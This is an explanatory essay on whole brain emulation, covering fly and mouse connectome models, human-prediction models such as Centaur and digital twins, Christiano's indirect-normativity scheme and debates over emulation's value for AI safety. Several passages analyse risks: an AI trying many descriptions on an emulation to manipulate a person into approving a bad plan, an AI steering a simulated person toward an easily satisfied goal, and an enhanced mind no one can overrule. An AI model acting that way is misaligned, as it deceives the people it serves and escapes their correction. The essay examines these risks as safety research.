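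They then activated other taste neurons in the model, and neurons that sense movement of the antennae, to see which cells responded. They also silenced neurons to find out which ones mattered. Experiments on real flies agreed with 91 per cent of 164 predictions. One new result was that a little-known group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. The model has only one adjustable number, so fitting alone could not have made it this accurate, and most of the accuracy comes from the wiring.

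Feeding and grooming were easy behaviours for the model, though, because they are short and largely innate. The model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also has no plasticity and leaves out the slower chemical signals that change an animal's state. Mineault adds that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and drives much of what a fly's brain does, while learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A method that works for a fly's feeding reflex may therefore fail for a person's decisions.

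In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems said it had "uploaded" the brain of a fly, and published a video of its brain model steering a simulated body. The company had combined three existing pieces of research: a model of the fly's visual system, which other researchers had trained to detect motion; an integrate-and-fire model of the brain, which received input from the visual model; and a published physical simulation of the body, with 87 joints. Shiu, who also co-wrote the emulation report, owns shares in the company.

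The word "uploaded" is an overstatement, because the brain model had the same gaps as Shiu's and its wiring map ended at the neck. A fly's brain controls its legs through the ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, so something other than measured wiring had to turn the brain's activity into steps.

A newer map covers the missing part. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September, describes the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The map has about 166,700 neurons, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date. It also shows how much individual flies can differ. According to MRC-LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, fewer than 5 per cent of the neurons in the male brain are specific to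 males or differ between the sexes, but these make so many connections that 12 per cent of its neurons are wired differently.

Within days, people were posting videos of the new connectome playing computer games, driving a robot and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault looked at the code where he could find it, and in most cases he found no complete loop from sensing to acting. The fly that played Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, developers had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program produced the behavior.

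### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, the neuroscientists Bingni Brunton, Elliott Abe and colleagues showed how misleading this kind of training can be. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how they connected a neural network based on the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fruit fly through another network, which they trained with deep learning. The fly walked realistically, even though its brain was modelled on a worm's.

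A worm has no legs, and its 300 neurons did not evolve to coordinate six of them, so the fly's ability to walk must have come from the training. The trained network learned to turn the fly's sensations into signals the worm's circuit could carry, and to turn the circuit's activity into leg movements. The circuit only had to respond differently enough to different inputs, as a great many circuits do. Training can make up for the wrong brain, and someone watching the fly walk could not tell that the brain was wrong.

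Lifelike behaviour can be weak evidence that a model's wiring is right. Suppose an observer thinks the wiring is equally likely to be right or badly wrong. Suppose also that, after training, a model has a 95 per cent chance of walking well if its wiring is right and a 90 per cent chance if it is wrong. Seeing the model walk well should raise the observer's probability that the wiring is right from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent. A more graceful walk would not be stronger evidence, because training can produce that too.

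The sphinx casts little doubt on Shiu's model, which had one fitted number and made predictions about particular neurons that experimenters then checked. It matters much more for models with a large trained part. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the connectome of a whole fly brain as the controller for a simulated fly. The connectome and the body both come from a fly, but the sphinx shows that successful walking alone cannot establish that a fly connectome was needed. That would require showing that the same training does clearly worse with a shuffled connectome or another animal's.

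Lappalainen and colleagues ran a test of this sort on the visual model that Eon later used. Training the model to detect motion had set some of its values, but its performance still depended strongly on correct connections and synapse signs. The model also reproduced known properties of real neurons in the fly's eye that it had not been trained to reproduce. Tests like these examine the model's internal workings, as the definition of emulation requires. A walking fly is evidence only about the model's outputs, so at best it shows that the model is a good simulation.

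This distinction would matter a great deal for safety. Anyone relying on an emulated person would want it to behave as that person would, even in situations where nobody could compare the two. If the resemblance came from training, the model could be lifelike in every test and still go wrong as soon as conditions changed.

### Mouse and human brains

Researchers have detailed models of only parts of the mouse brain. The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse, then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, which contained about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected just over 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. The Allen Institute has modelled a column of visual cortex with 52,000 detailed neurons, and other laboratories have confirmed some of the model's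 predictions about the circuit.

The earlier Blue Brain Project built a larger model, of 4.2 million neurons in a rat's cortex, before it had a connectome. Its software placed realistically shaped neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected them where they came close together, and removed connections until the density of synapses looked right. The model's activity resembled that of a living rat in several respects. Critics replied that its wiring was realistic only on average and that quite different settings could have produced similar activity.

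Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network, without a wiring map, on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films. It learned to predict how individual neurons would respond to films that were not in its training data. By the definitions above, the network is a good simulation, so it is possible to predict a brain's responses without emulating the brain.

The mouse is also the first animal on the list for which nobody expects to record every neuron. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can follow single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that modellers will have to work out how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. Modellers would learn to do this in small animals, where they can measure the neurons' behaviour as well as their structure and molecules, and then apply the method to larger brains. Nobody has yet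 solved this problem, and every plan for a human emulation depends on solving it.

Recording from people is harder still, because the optical methods require genetically altered neurons. During brain surgery, doctors can insert a thin probe that records about a hundred neurons for 10 to 20 minutes. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail is a cubic millimetre that surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Only 104 of the neurons had been proofread when the team released the data.

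Researchers at Fudan University in China have already simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, running 86 billion simple neurons on a supercomputer with about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Simulating five minutes of brain activity took around ten hours. They estimated the wiring from an MRI of one researcher's head, though MRI scans are far too coarse to show neurons, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The project showed that a computer can handle a network of this size, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how a particular human brain behaves.

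### Computing power, cost and timelines

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need about 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. That is over 100 million operations per second for each neuron, at least ten times Schons's figure for a simple neuron. The estimates are rough. For the mouse, the full report gives about 0.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, but the online summary gives 5 to 10 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Schons thinks about 20,000 GPUs could run a human brain model with very simple neurons. Such a machine would spend most of its time moving data, because each neuron must receive signals from thousands of others whose data may be on different processors.

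A large data centre could supply this much hardware today, so computing power is not the main obstacle. Scanning technology is much further from ready. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on zebrafish larvae has cost about $100 per neuron. For a mouse or rat, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Mapping a whole brain for a billion dollars would require the full cost to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and about one cent per neuron for a human.

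Automatic proofreading could quickly lower the cost of mapping a brain's connections. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. If software takes over nearly all the proofreading, Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars at most. A human brain is more than a thousand times larger, so its first connectome would cost about $100 billion. The raw images would fill 1 to 2.8 billion terabytes, depending on how much data each image point takes up, though compression might reduce this a hundredfold.

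Schons thinks an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, is possible within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, the first convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50, which could delay a human emulation almost to the end of the century.

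These dates are based on conversations with experts and on past trends. His human budget is lower than his own estimate for the connectome alone, so it makes sense only if scanning becomes much cheaper. The bigger uncertainty is whether anyone will learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, because nobody has done this yet and there is no trend to extrapolate.

Faster progress in AI might bring the dates forward, but Schons doubts it will by much. The work has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue, where chemistry limits the speed. AI has already transformed neuron tracing, which is a software problem. It could also help infer function from structure, but only once laboratories have collected the recordings it would need to learn from.

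Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, because no single brain will yield enough. He expects them to be generic people, without a particular individual's memories and personality. He regards a faithful copy of one person as a further and more speculative step, but predicting a particular person's choices by emulation would require such a copy.

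## Predicting what a person would do or approve

If somebody did build a faithful emulation of one person, an AI system could use it to predict that person's choices. Turchin only sketches the argument for doing so. In full it has four steps:

1. A description of someone's values that is much shorter than a description of their brain leaves out things that affect their choices.
2. These omissions matter most in rare, difficult choices, where a powerful AI system most needs guidance.
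3. A model of the whole brain omits nothing that matters, so it predicts such choices better than any shorter description.
4. An AI system could therefore test its plans on the model and drop any plan the person would reject, without ever learning a list of the person's values.

Turchin thinks that 80 per cent accuracy, which would satisfy the T-shirt manufacturer in his example, is not enough for a case like *Sophie's Choice*, a novel in which a woman in a Nazi camp has to decide which of her children will die. A high average accuracy can also hide an error about a momentous choice. A predictor that got 999 everyday choices right and was wrong only about whether the person would agree to be uploaded would still be 99.9 per cent accurate.

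Unlike value learning, prediction avoids the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because a predictor doesn't have to separate a person's wants from their habits and biases. It needs only the policy π that these produce together, which a good enough brain model would supply. But the model would reproduce the person's mistakes as accurately as their values.

The third step holds for a perfect brain model but may fail for a real one. An emulation of someone who is afraid of heights might accept a parachute jump if some of its synapses were set too weak, even though a friend who knows only about the fear can predict that the person would refuse.

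### Christiano's formal version

The most fully worked-out proposal of this kind is Christiano's scheme for taking an AI's goal from a virtual human. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out to define a goal so precisely that a machine could pursue it, without first settling what is good. The construction goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers record one person's brain in great detail.
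2. They define a model *H* of that person as the simplest program that reproduces the recordings.
3. They specify a virtual environment *E* in which *H* can think for centuries, with a very powerful computer and the ability to make copies of itself.
4. They define *U* as the utility function that *H* settles on at the end.
5. The AI takes the action with the highest expected value of *U*.

*Indirect decision theory*, an essay with a similar approach, defines the utility of a possible world as how good the essay's writer would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". It also argues that people can leave the AI to work out what it means for an action to lead to a world.

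The AI needs only a definition of *U* and some way of estimating it, so nobody has to be able to run such a simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post that is mostly critical of the scheme, compares *U* to the number of primes below 2<sup>2<sup>100</sup></sup>. Nobody will ever count these primes, but their number is definite and can be estimated. By the prime number theorem, there are about *N*/ln *N* primes below any large number *N*. *The formal goal is a pointer* defends similar plans in the same way, arguing that a very capable AI will form a good model of human values anyway, so its designers need only specify which part of its knowledge its goal refers to.

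Christiano claimed only that this was the first precise goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" when a machine pursues it without restrictions. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

Any workable model of a brain has to simplify it, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that each simplification is also an ethical decision. Hungry people are less generous and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But knowing what hunger is like is part of why people care about the starving. The designers would also have to choose whose brain to use, what surroundings to simulate and how long to let the model think, and few people have any intuitions about how long that should be.

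The same post raises a concern about small errors in *U*. Suppose the simulated person's final answer is right about everything except privacy, which it leaves out. This would hardly matter for ranking ordinary plans, but an AI looking for the plan that scores highest on *U* would give up all privacy for the slightest gain in anything else. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimises for it.

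Another critic objected that, with so much computing power, the simulated person might work out what the AI was going to do. The AI could then choose its behaviour to influence the person's answer, pushing them towards a definition of value that is easy to satisfy. One reply is that the AI cannot influence a simulated person who ignores it, but the designers would then have to make sure that the person ignored it for centuries.

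Christiano has since given two reasons for preferring a different approach. First, an AI might be able to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. Second, people who have spent centuries in a simulation would be very unlike anyone alive, so they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. His later version relies instead on what people living in the real world, protected by their AI, would say about their own future.

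### Predicting people without a scan

Nobody can carry out even the first step of Christiano's construction today. Several groups have instead tried to predict people from records of what they say and do, which are far easier to obtain. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model made by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on the results of 160 psychology experiments. They covered about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices in tasks such as gambling games and memory tests, all written out in plain English.

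The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Before each choice, Centaur read what the participant had done so far and assigned a probability *p* to each option. Its score was the average of −ln *p* for the choices participants made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and a collection of specialised psychological models 0.56. Since e<sup>−0.44</sup> is about 0.64, Centaur did as well as a model that always gave the participant's choice a probability of 64 per cent. The equivalent figures are 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models.

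Centaur also predicted people's behaviour better than Llama did when the researchers changed a game's story from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a game with two, or used logic problems, which they had left out of its training. In another test, it predicted people's moves in economic games 64 per cent of the time, but an artificial player's moves only 35 per cent of the time. People also predict other people better than they predict artificial players, so Centaur seems to have learned something particular to human behaviour.

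*Not Even Wrong* (2025) disputes this reading. It argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, and that the same method would fit almost any data with regular patterns, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether accurate predictions show that Centaur works as a human mind does. Someone who only wants predictions can ignore this until the situation changes, when a model that has learned the patterns but not their causes is more likely to fail. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) gives this concern some support. Across fourteen models of the same type, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, size did not limit prediction on familiar experiments, but larger models did better on unfamiliar ones. Good results on familiar tasks are therefore a poor guide to performance on new ones.

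Centaur learns from large numbers of people, but checking plans with a particular person requires a model of that person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults to build such models. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them about their life story and their views on social issues. The participants then answered a long social survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

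The researchers gave this material to a language model, withholding each answer it had to predict, and told it to answer as the participant would. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. Its results on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, were as follows:

| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
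| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, race and similar details | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, using a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Reports of this work often quote the first version's figure of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulation was 85 per cent as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers, not that it got 85 per cent of all answers right. On the same scale, the combined simulation now scores 72.8 / 79.5, or about 92 per cent.

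Predictions were much worse for the economic games. Knowing more about a participant did not improve them, and they were no closer to the person's real choices than the group's average choice was. The simulated people behaved too much like textbook profit-seekers. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. This is a serious limitation for predicting conduct rather than opinions.

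A larger test with new questions was also discouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", language models each supplied with one person's answers to more than 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that these twins had earlier reached 71.7 per cent accuracy, about 88 per cent of the participants' own consistency, but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects. The new test measured 164 outcomes across 19 studies of subjects such as hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation.

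The twins' answers were 74.8 per cent accurate on average. The measure gives credit for near misses, so predicting 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale counts as 83 per cent accurate. Random answers scored 62.9 per cent, a model given no information about the person scored 73.4, and one given only demographic details scored 74.6. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only 0.20. The twins therefore predicted roughly how people in general would answer, but very little of how one person would differ from another.

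Peng and colleagues also doubted the original interview study, because its data were not public and the interviews might have overlapped with the test questions. In the revised study, Park and colleagues removed overlapping questions and still found a clear benefit from the interviews, but the interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions. The two studies are compatible if personal information helps mainly with subjects close to those the person has already discussed.

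Groups are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that, without using interviews, correctly predicts the direction of differences between groups on opinion surveys 84.3 per cent of the time. A government could use it to estimate how older voters would react to a policy, but not how one particular voter would.

These results partly support Turchin's first two steps, since short descriptions predict familiar opinions fairly well but do badly with money and new subjects. They also suggest that a brain scan would add little in ordinary cases. When Park and colleagues removed 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. On their survey questions, the best simulation without special training came within seven percentage points of the participants' own consistency. An emulation could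 exceed that consistency only by also capturing the passing moods that make people answer differently two weeks later.

### From one choice to a long deliberation

Predicting someone's next choice is much easier than predicting a whole series of choices. Suppose a person plays 100 rounds of a game with two slot machines, and one machine pays out more often until round 50, when the other becomes better. The person starts with the first machine, notices the change after a while, and switches to the second for the remaining rounds. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will be right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if the model plays the game by itself, it will never switch machines.

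In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of this problem in Centaur. When it played such a game based on its own earlier choices instead of a person's, it adapted only weakly when the better machine changed, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama was worse at predicting single choices but behaved more naturally when it played alone. The comparison data for this game came from a simple mathematical model of learning, not from real players. Centaur also behaved differently from people in two other tasks, for which the researchers used human data. In one of them, a card-sorting test in which the hidden rule keeps changing, it was much more likely than people to stick to an old rule or lose track of the right one.

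Binz and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about one of these tasks. When Centaur played by itself, it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed during the game and found that, despite these similar averages, Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more rounds left.

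Small errors also add up over a long run. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets *n* steps right in a row with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. With 99 per cent accuracy and 100 steps, this is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of no errors is about 1 in 23,000. Christiano's simulated person is supposed to think for centuries. If that involved one important step a day for 300 years, a model with 99.999 per cent accuracy would have about a one in three chance of making no mistakes.

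Errors in a real deliberation would not be independent, which could make the outcome better or worse. People check their reasoning and talk to each other, so the simulated person might catch many slips, and different routes might lead to the same conclusion. But later reasoning can also rest on an early mistake. If the model makes the person slightly too trusting, they might accept one bad argument in the first year and spend the next century building on it. A brain model without plasticity couldn't learn from its own thinking, and one whose lifelike behaviour came from training, as with the digital sphinx, might have nothing to stop its reasoning from drifting.

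There may also be no single correct result for the model to match. When Park and colleagues repeated their survey after two weeks, people changed about one answer in five. If the same person deliberated for 300 years twice, a chance remark in the first month of one run might lead them to a different philosophy by the end. Even a perfectly faithful emulation might therefore produce only one of many conclusions the person could have reached.

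### What someone would do, what they would approve and what is right

Suppose a woman inherits money from her aunt, who had told her privately that half of it was for a cousin. No document mentions the cousin. An AI system that manages her finances is considering whether to send him his half, and it has a perfect emulation of her to consult.

The system can predict what she would do by putting her emulation in the same position. The emulation keeps the money, as she would.

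Whether she would approve of the transfer depends on how and when the system asks her. She says no if it asks just after she has quarrelled with her cousin, but yes if it asks after she has reread her aunt's letters. The emulation predicts both answers correctly, but this does not settle which one the system should follow. Somebody has to decide when to ask, how much to tell her and how long to let her think. Her answer also leaves out her reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences do not capture the full content of people's values, and she might say yes out of fairness, guilt or a wish to avoid an argument. Each motive would lead to a different decision the next time a promise conflicts with her interests.

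A perfect predictor of a person's approval would also be very useful for manipulating her. Suppose the system has a bad plan, and each way of describing it has an independent 1 per cent chance of winning her approval. If the system tries 1,000 descriptions on the emulation, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or more than 99.99 per cent. It could then present that description to her. It is therefore much safer to use the emulation to check a few plans, with descriptions that somebody else has fixed in advance, than to let a system search for whatever she will accept.

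Whether the cousin ought to have the money is an ethical question, and the emulation can only show what she thinks the answer is. She could be wrong, and a more accurate emulation would reproduce her error more exactly. A perfect model of a sadist, for example, would correctly predict approval of cruelty. Dale and Saad make the general point in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that it is far from obvious that AI systems should follow human preferences at all.

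Some philosophers would reply that what someone should value is just what an idealised version of that person, with full information and time to think, would value. A perfect predictor could then answer the ethical question too, if somebody specified the right idealisation. *On the limits of idealized values* finds three problems with this view. It is circular, because people need values to decide which changes would make them wiser and which would merely make them different. It is indeterminate, because different ways of idealising the same person may lead to different values, with no further fact that makes one of them authoritative. And it is too passive, because it treats people's values as something for them to discover, when they must partly decide for themselves what to care about.

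Idealised judgement can still be a useful guide. Christiano has suggested proceeding in small steps, each of which the people at the previous step would endorse, beginning with obvious improvements such as removing the threat of extinction. The woman with the inheritance could do the same on a smaller scale, without an emulation, by waiting until she had calmed down and reread the letters, then making the decision herself.

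## Would an emulated person make AI safer?

An AI system could use an emulation only to predict what somebody would do or approve of, but many supporters of emulation research want emulated people to do safety research, or even to become the first superhuman minds. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report on a meeting of thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, describes emulation as a way to get software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Nobody would need to define human values or teach them to the software, because it would have them from the start.

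### Workers, successors and specimens

The most common proposal is to copy people who have earned trust. A laboratory might scan a few experienced safety researchers, run many copies faster than real time, and get years of research done in months. A more ambitious plan is to make one emulation gradually more intelligent, which Bostrom calls augmentation, so that the first superhuman mind would have started out as a person. Researchers could also study an emulation without enhancing it, to learn how a brain produces kindness and how an AI system might be built to have it too.

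Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, suggests that emulated workers could also do jobs that companies would otherwise want artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to do. This would make a ban on AGI easier to maintain.

The safety of enhancing an emulated person depends completely on that person's values, because nobody could overrule the enhanced mind once it was powerful enough. A vain or slightly cruel person might keep those faults after enhancement and have far more power to act on them. An emulated researcher's values matter less if other people can check the work. They can check a mathematical proof without trusting its author, but much of safety research consists of judgements about which methods to rely on, and a researcher who wanted power could recommend a method with a hidden weakness.

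A specimen doesn't need good values. Researchers could study the brain of someone who rarely acts with compassion and still learn how compassion arises, provided the relevant circuits are there. The specimen's values do matter if an AI system takes that person's preferences as its goal, as in Christiano's scheme.

There are easier ways to learn about human values than studying an emulated person, however. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong writer djbinder, points out that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing. Researchers can also interview living people and run experiments with them, whereas current scanning methods destroy the brain.

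### The cost of an hour's thought

According to the Foresight Institute's report, emulation can help with AI safety only if AGI does not arrive very soon, a concerted effort can speed up emulation considerably, and doing so does not create other dangers or ethical problems.

djbinder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, while even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. AGI could then speed up what remained of the work, but it could not make neurons grow faster in a dish. djbinder allows 3 to 12 months for working out how neurons change as they learn, 2 to 4 months for testing the method on a mouse, and 2 to 4 months for scanning a person. These stages mostly have to follow one another, so they add up to between 7 and 20 months, during which other AI systems would go on improving.

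The analysis also estimates what an emulation would cost to run. djbinder used Anthropic's model Claude extensively for the writing and rough calculations, so the arithmetic is worth checking.

A computer that updated every synapse in a human brain 10,000 times a second would need about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a top-end AI chip, can do about 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations of the relevant kind per second, so the simulation would take about 209,000 of them. But a neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second, so nearly all of the updates would change nothing. A program that updated a synapse only when a signal arrived would need much less computing power.

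Memory then becomes the limit, because the computer has to store the state of every synapse, whether or not it is active. djbinder estimates that this takes 3 to 5 petabytes, including the data needed for long-term learning. Each H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the data would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips. djbinder estimates 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with a central figure of 20,000, but 20,000 chips hold only 1.6 petabytes. So the central figure looks two or three times too low, unless programmers can compress the data.

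At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. The larger numbers of chips would cost $75,000 to $125,000 an hour. The emulation could not make up for this by thinking very fast. Each step of the model simulates a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each step can take at most 20 microseconds. Each chip needs about 11 microseconds to update its share of the neurons, which leaves 9 for everything else. At ten times human speed, the whole step would have to fit into 10 microseconds, which is less time than the neuron update alone takes.

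The table shows what $40,000 would buy, using djbinder's central figure for the emulation.

| Spent on | Buys |
|---|---|
| One emulation | 1 to 5 hours of one person's thought |
| Senior staff at $200 an hour | 200 hours of work |
| A leading AI model that needs 8 to 16 chips per copy | 1,250 to 2,500 hours of the model's work |

An hour of emulated thought would thus cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of the same person's time. If the price of computing halved every two years, the gap would close in about 11 to 15 years, but other AI would become cheaper over the same period. There would also be few copies. djbinder uses a forecast of AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s worldwide at the end of 2026, and one per cent of those could run 20 emulations, far short of the workforce that Byrnes's economic suggestion would require.

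Developers might reduce the computing power needed by training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, a method called distillation. djbinder thinks this could work for a few seconds of behaviour but is much less sure it could reproduce how a person's beliefs develop over months. Distillation also brings back the digital sphinx problem, since a network trained to behave like a person may have little in common with that person internally.

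The cost of running an emulation matters less if the emulation is only an object of study, since researchers might run it only occasionally. A reviewer of Byrnes's essay suggested that an AI system could infer human values by examining an emulation, even one that ran too slowly for any other use.

### What half-finished emulations would be good for

An emulation project could also make matters worse by failing. Benson-Tilsen (2026), in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, agrees that a true emulation of a person would be very valuable, but he thinks the attempt to build one would probably speed up more dangerous kinds of AI. His argument has four steps:

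1. A faithful emulation has to reproduce many different features of the brain, some of which are much harder to measure than others.
2. Researchers will therefore reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent long before they can reproduce a whole person.
3. AI developers can take these partial results and fill the gaps with machine learning, without caring whether the product thinks like a human being.
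4. Most emulation projects that make progress will stop partway, so their main effect will be to speed up other AI.

He guesses that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would be bad for humanity, and that solving nearly all of them would be very good.

He counts even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial emulation, so the term covers systems that don't talk or seem human. It also covers a working emulation of a mouse brain, because someone else could enlarge its cortex many times over and train the result on any task they liked. An emulation project might itself be tempted to use training to replace brain mechanisms it could not measure. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then drift as its inhuman learning rules took effect.

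An emulation project could try to keep its results secret, or avoid the danger by leaving out the rules by which neurons learn. Benson-Tilsen doubts that such a large project could stay secret for the years it would need. He thinks an emulation without learning rules would be accurate for a minute or so and about as useful as a language model.

The historical evidence gives little support to his fear. djbinder finds that neuroscience seems to have contributed almost nothing to AI in the past five years, and estimates that it will account for about 3 per cent of future progress. Investing $100 million in emulation research would be equivalent to about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.21 per cent, so the investment would bring AGI forward by less than a day for each year remaining until it arrives. Benson-Tilsen accepts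 that few ideas have passed from brains to AI so far, but thinks this is because nobody has yet got far with emulating brains. An estimate based on past research is weak evidence about a project that is close to success.

One commenter argued that the leak would hardly matter, because AI companies are making rapid progress without help from brain research. Benson-Tilsen replied that this undermines the reason for building an emulation. The plan assumes that an emulated person could do something important that existing AI cannot. If so, the project will have put that ability into a computer before it has a complete person, and others could copy it. This is a good reply, but it also limits his own argument, because a partial emulation can add less to ordinary AI as that AI comes closer to matching people at everything.

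Byrnes agrees that an organisation aiming at a full human emulation would probably do harm, but he defends mapping connectomes. His defence rests on a distinction between the brain's general learning algorithms and its innate drives. The learning algorithms run in the cortex and a few other regions, and anyone who understood them could build a powerful AI. The drives, which include hunger, loneliness and probably the basis of compassion, are in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes wants scientists to understand the drives well before they understand the learning algorithms, because otherwise they may know how to build a brain-like AI but not how to make it care about anyone.

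He argues that a wiring map would help much more with the drives than with the cortex. In the cortex, the map shows the result of learning but only indirectly how it happened, much as a trained network's parameters do not reveal the training method. Scientists have also already published tens of thousands of papers on small pieces of cortex. The drives come from a few thousand groups of neurons that each do something different, and laboratories characterise only about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 2,000 groups would take two centuries. A complete map would show researchers which groups to study first, though it would not explain them by itself.

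In their exchange under the 2026 post, Benson-Tilsen conceded that his argument was not mainly about projects that only make maps. He still suspected that publishing a whole connectome would make partial emulations easier, and he doubted that studying drives alone would reveal how values stay stable in a mind that can rewrite itself. Byrnes replied that nobody demands a guarantee of stable values from the next generation of humans. They also disagreed about what to aim for. Benson-Tilsen mostly wants to delay AGI, and for that purpose even a small leak does harm, with little benefit to offset it. Byrnes expects somebody to build AGI eventually, so he would accept a small risk of speeding it up in return for knowledge that could make it safer.

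For AI safety, the case for a map of the brain's innate drives is stronger than the case for a running emulation. The map takes far fewer resources to use, could help even if nobody ever emulates a person, and does not require anyone to trust an emulation.

### Small errors and great power

To trust an emulated person, we must first trust that the emulation is accurate. Errors in how neurons fire from moment to moment may do limited damage, since patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Errors in the learning rules are more worrying. djbinder compares them to the effects of drugs. Some antidepressants change how people process emotions, benzodiazepines interfere with forming memories, and a change to one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore stay recognisable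 but change in character. djbinder thinks an attempt to upload someone could easily produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane".

One reply is that progress in emulation is easier to check than progress in alignment. Researchers could start with flies and mice, compare each emulation with living animals, and move on to primates only once the tests went well. These tests would catch large errors, such as an emulated mouse that could not learn a maze, but would be much less likely to show whether an emulated person would still be honest after a year of unusual stress. Scientists have no agreed standard for when an emulation is good enough, according to a researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute.

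Another option is to run each copy only briefly. A laboratory could start every copy from the same saved state, give it a small part of a problem, and stop it before errors built up. Other copies would check and combine the answers. In the discussion of his post, Benson-Tilsen guessed that copies lasting half an hour would probably achieve little, because they could not understand a hard problem well enough to tell good ideas from bad ones. He found 5 to 10 hours more plausible, and thought a month would probably be enough. Over a month, however, a copy would need to form new memories and concepts, so its learning rules would have to be nearly right.

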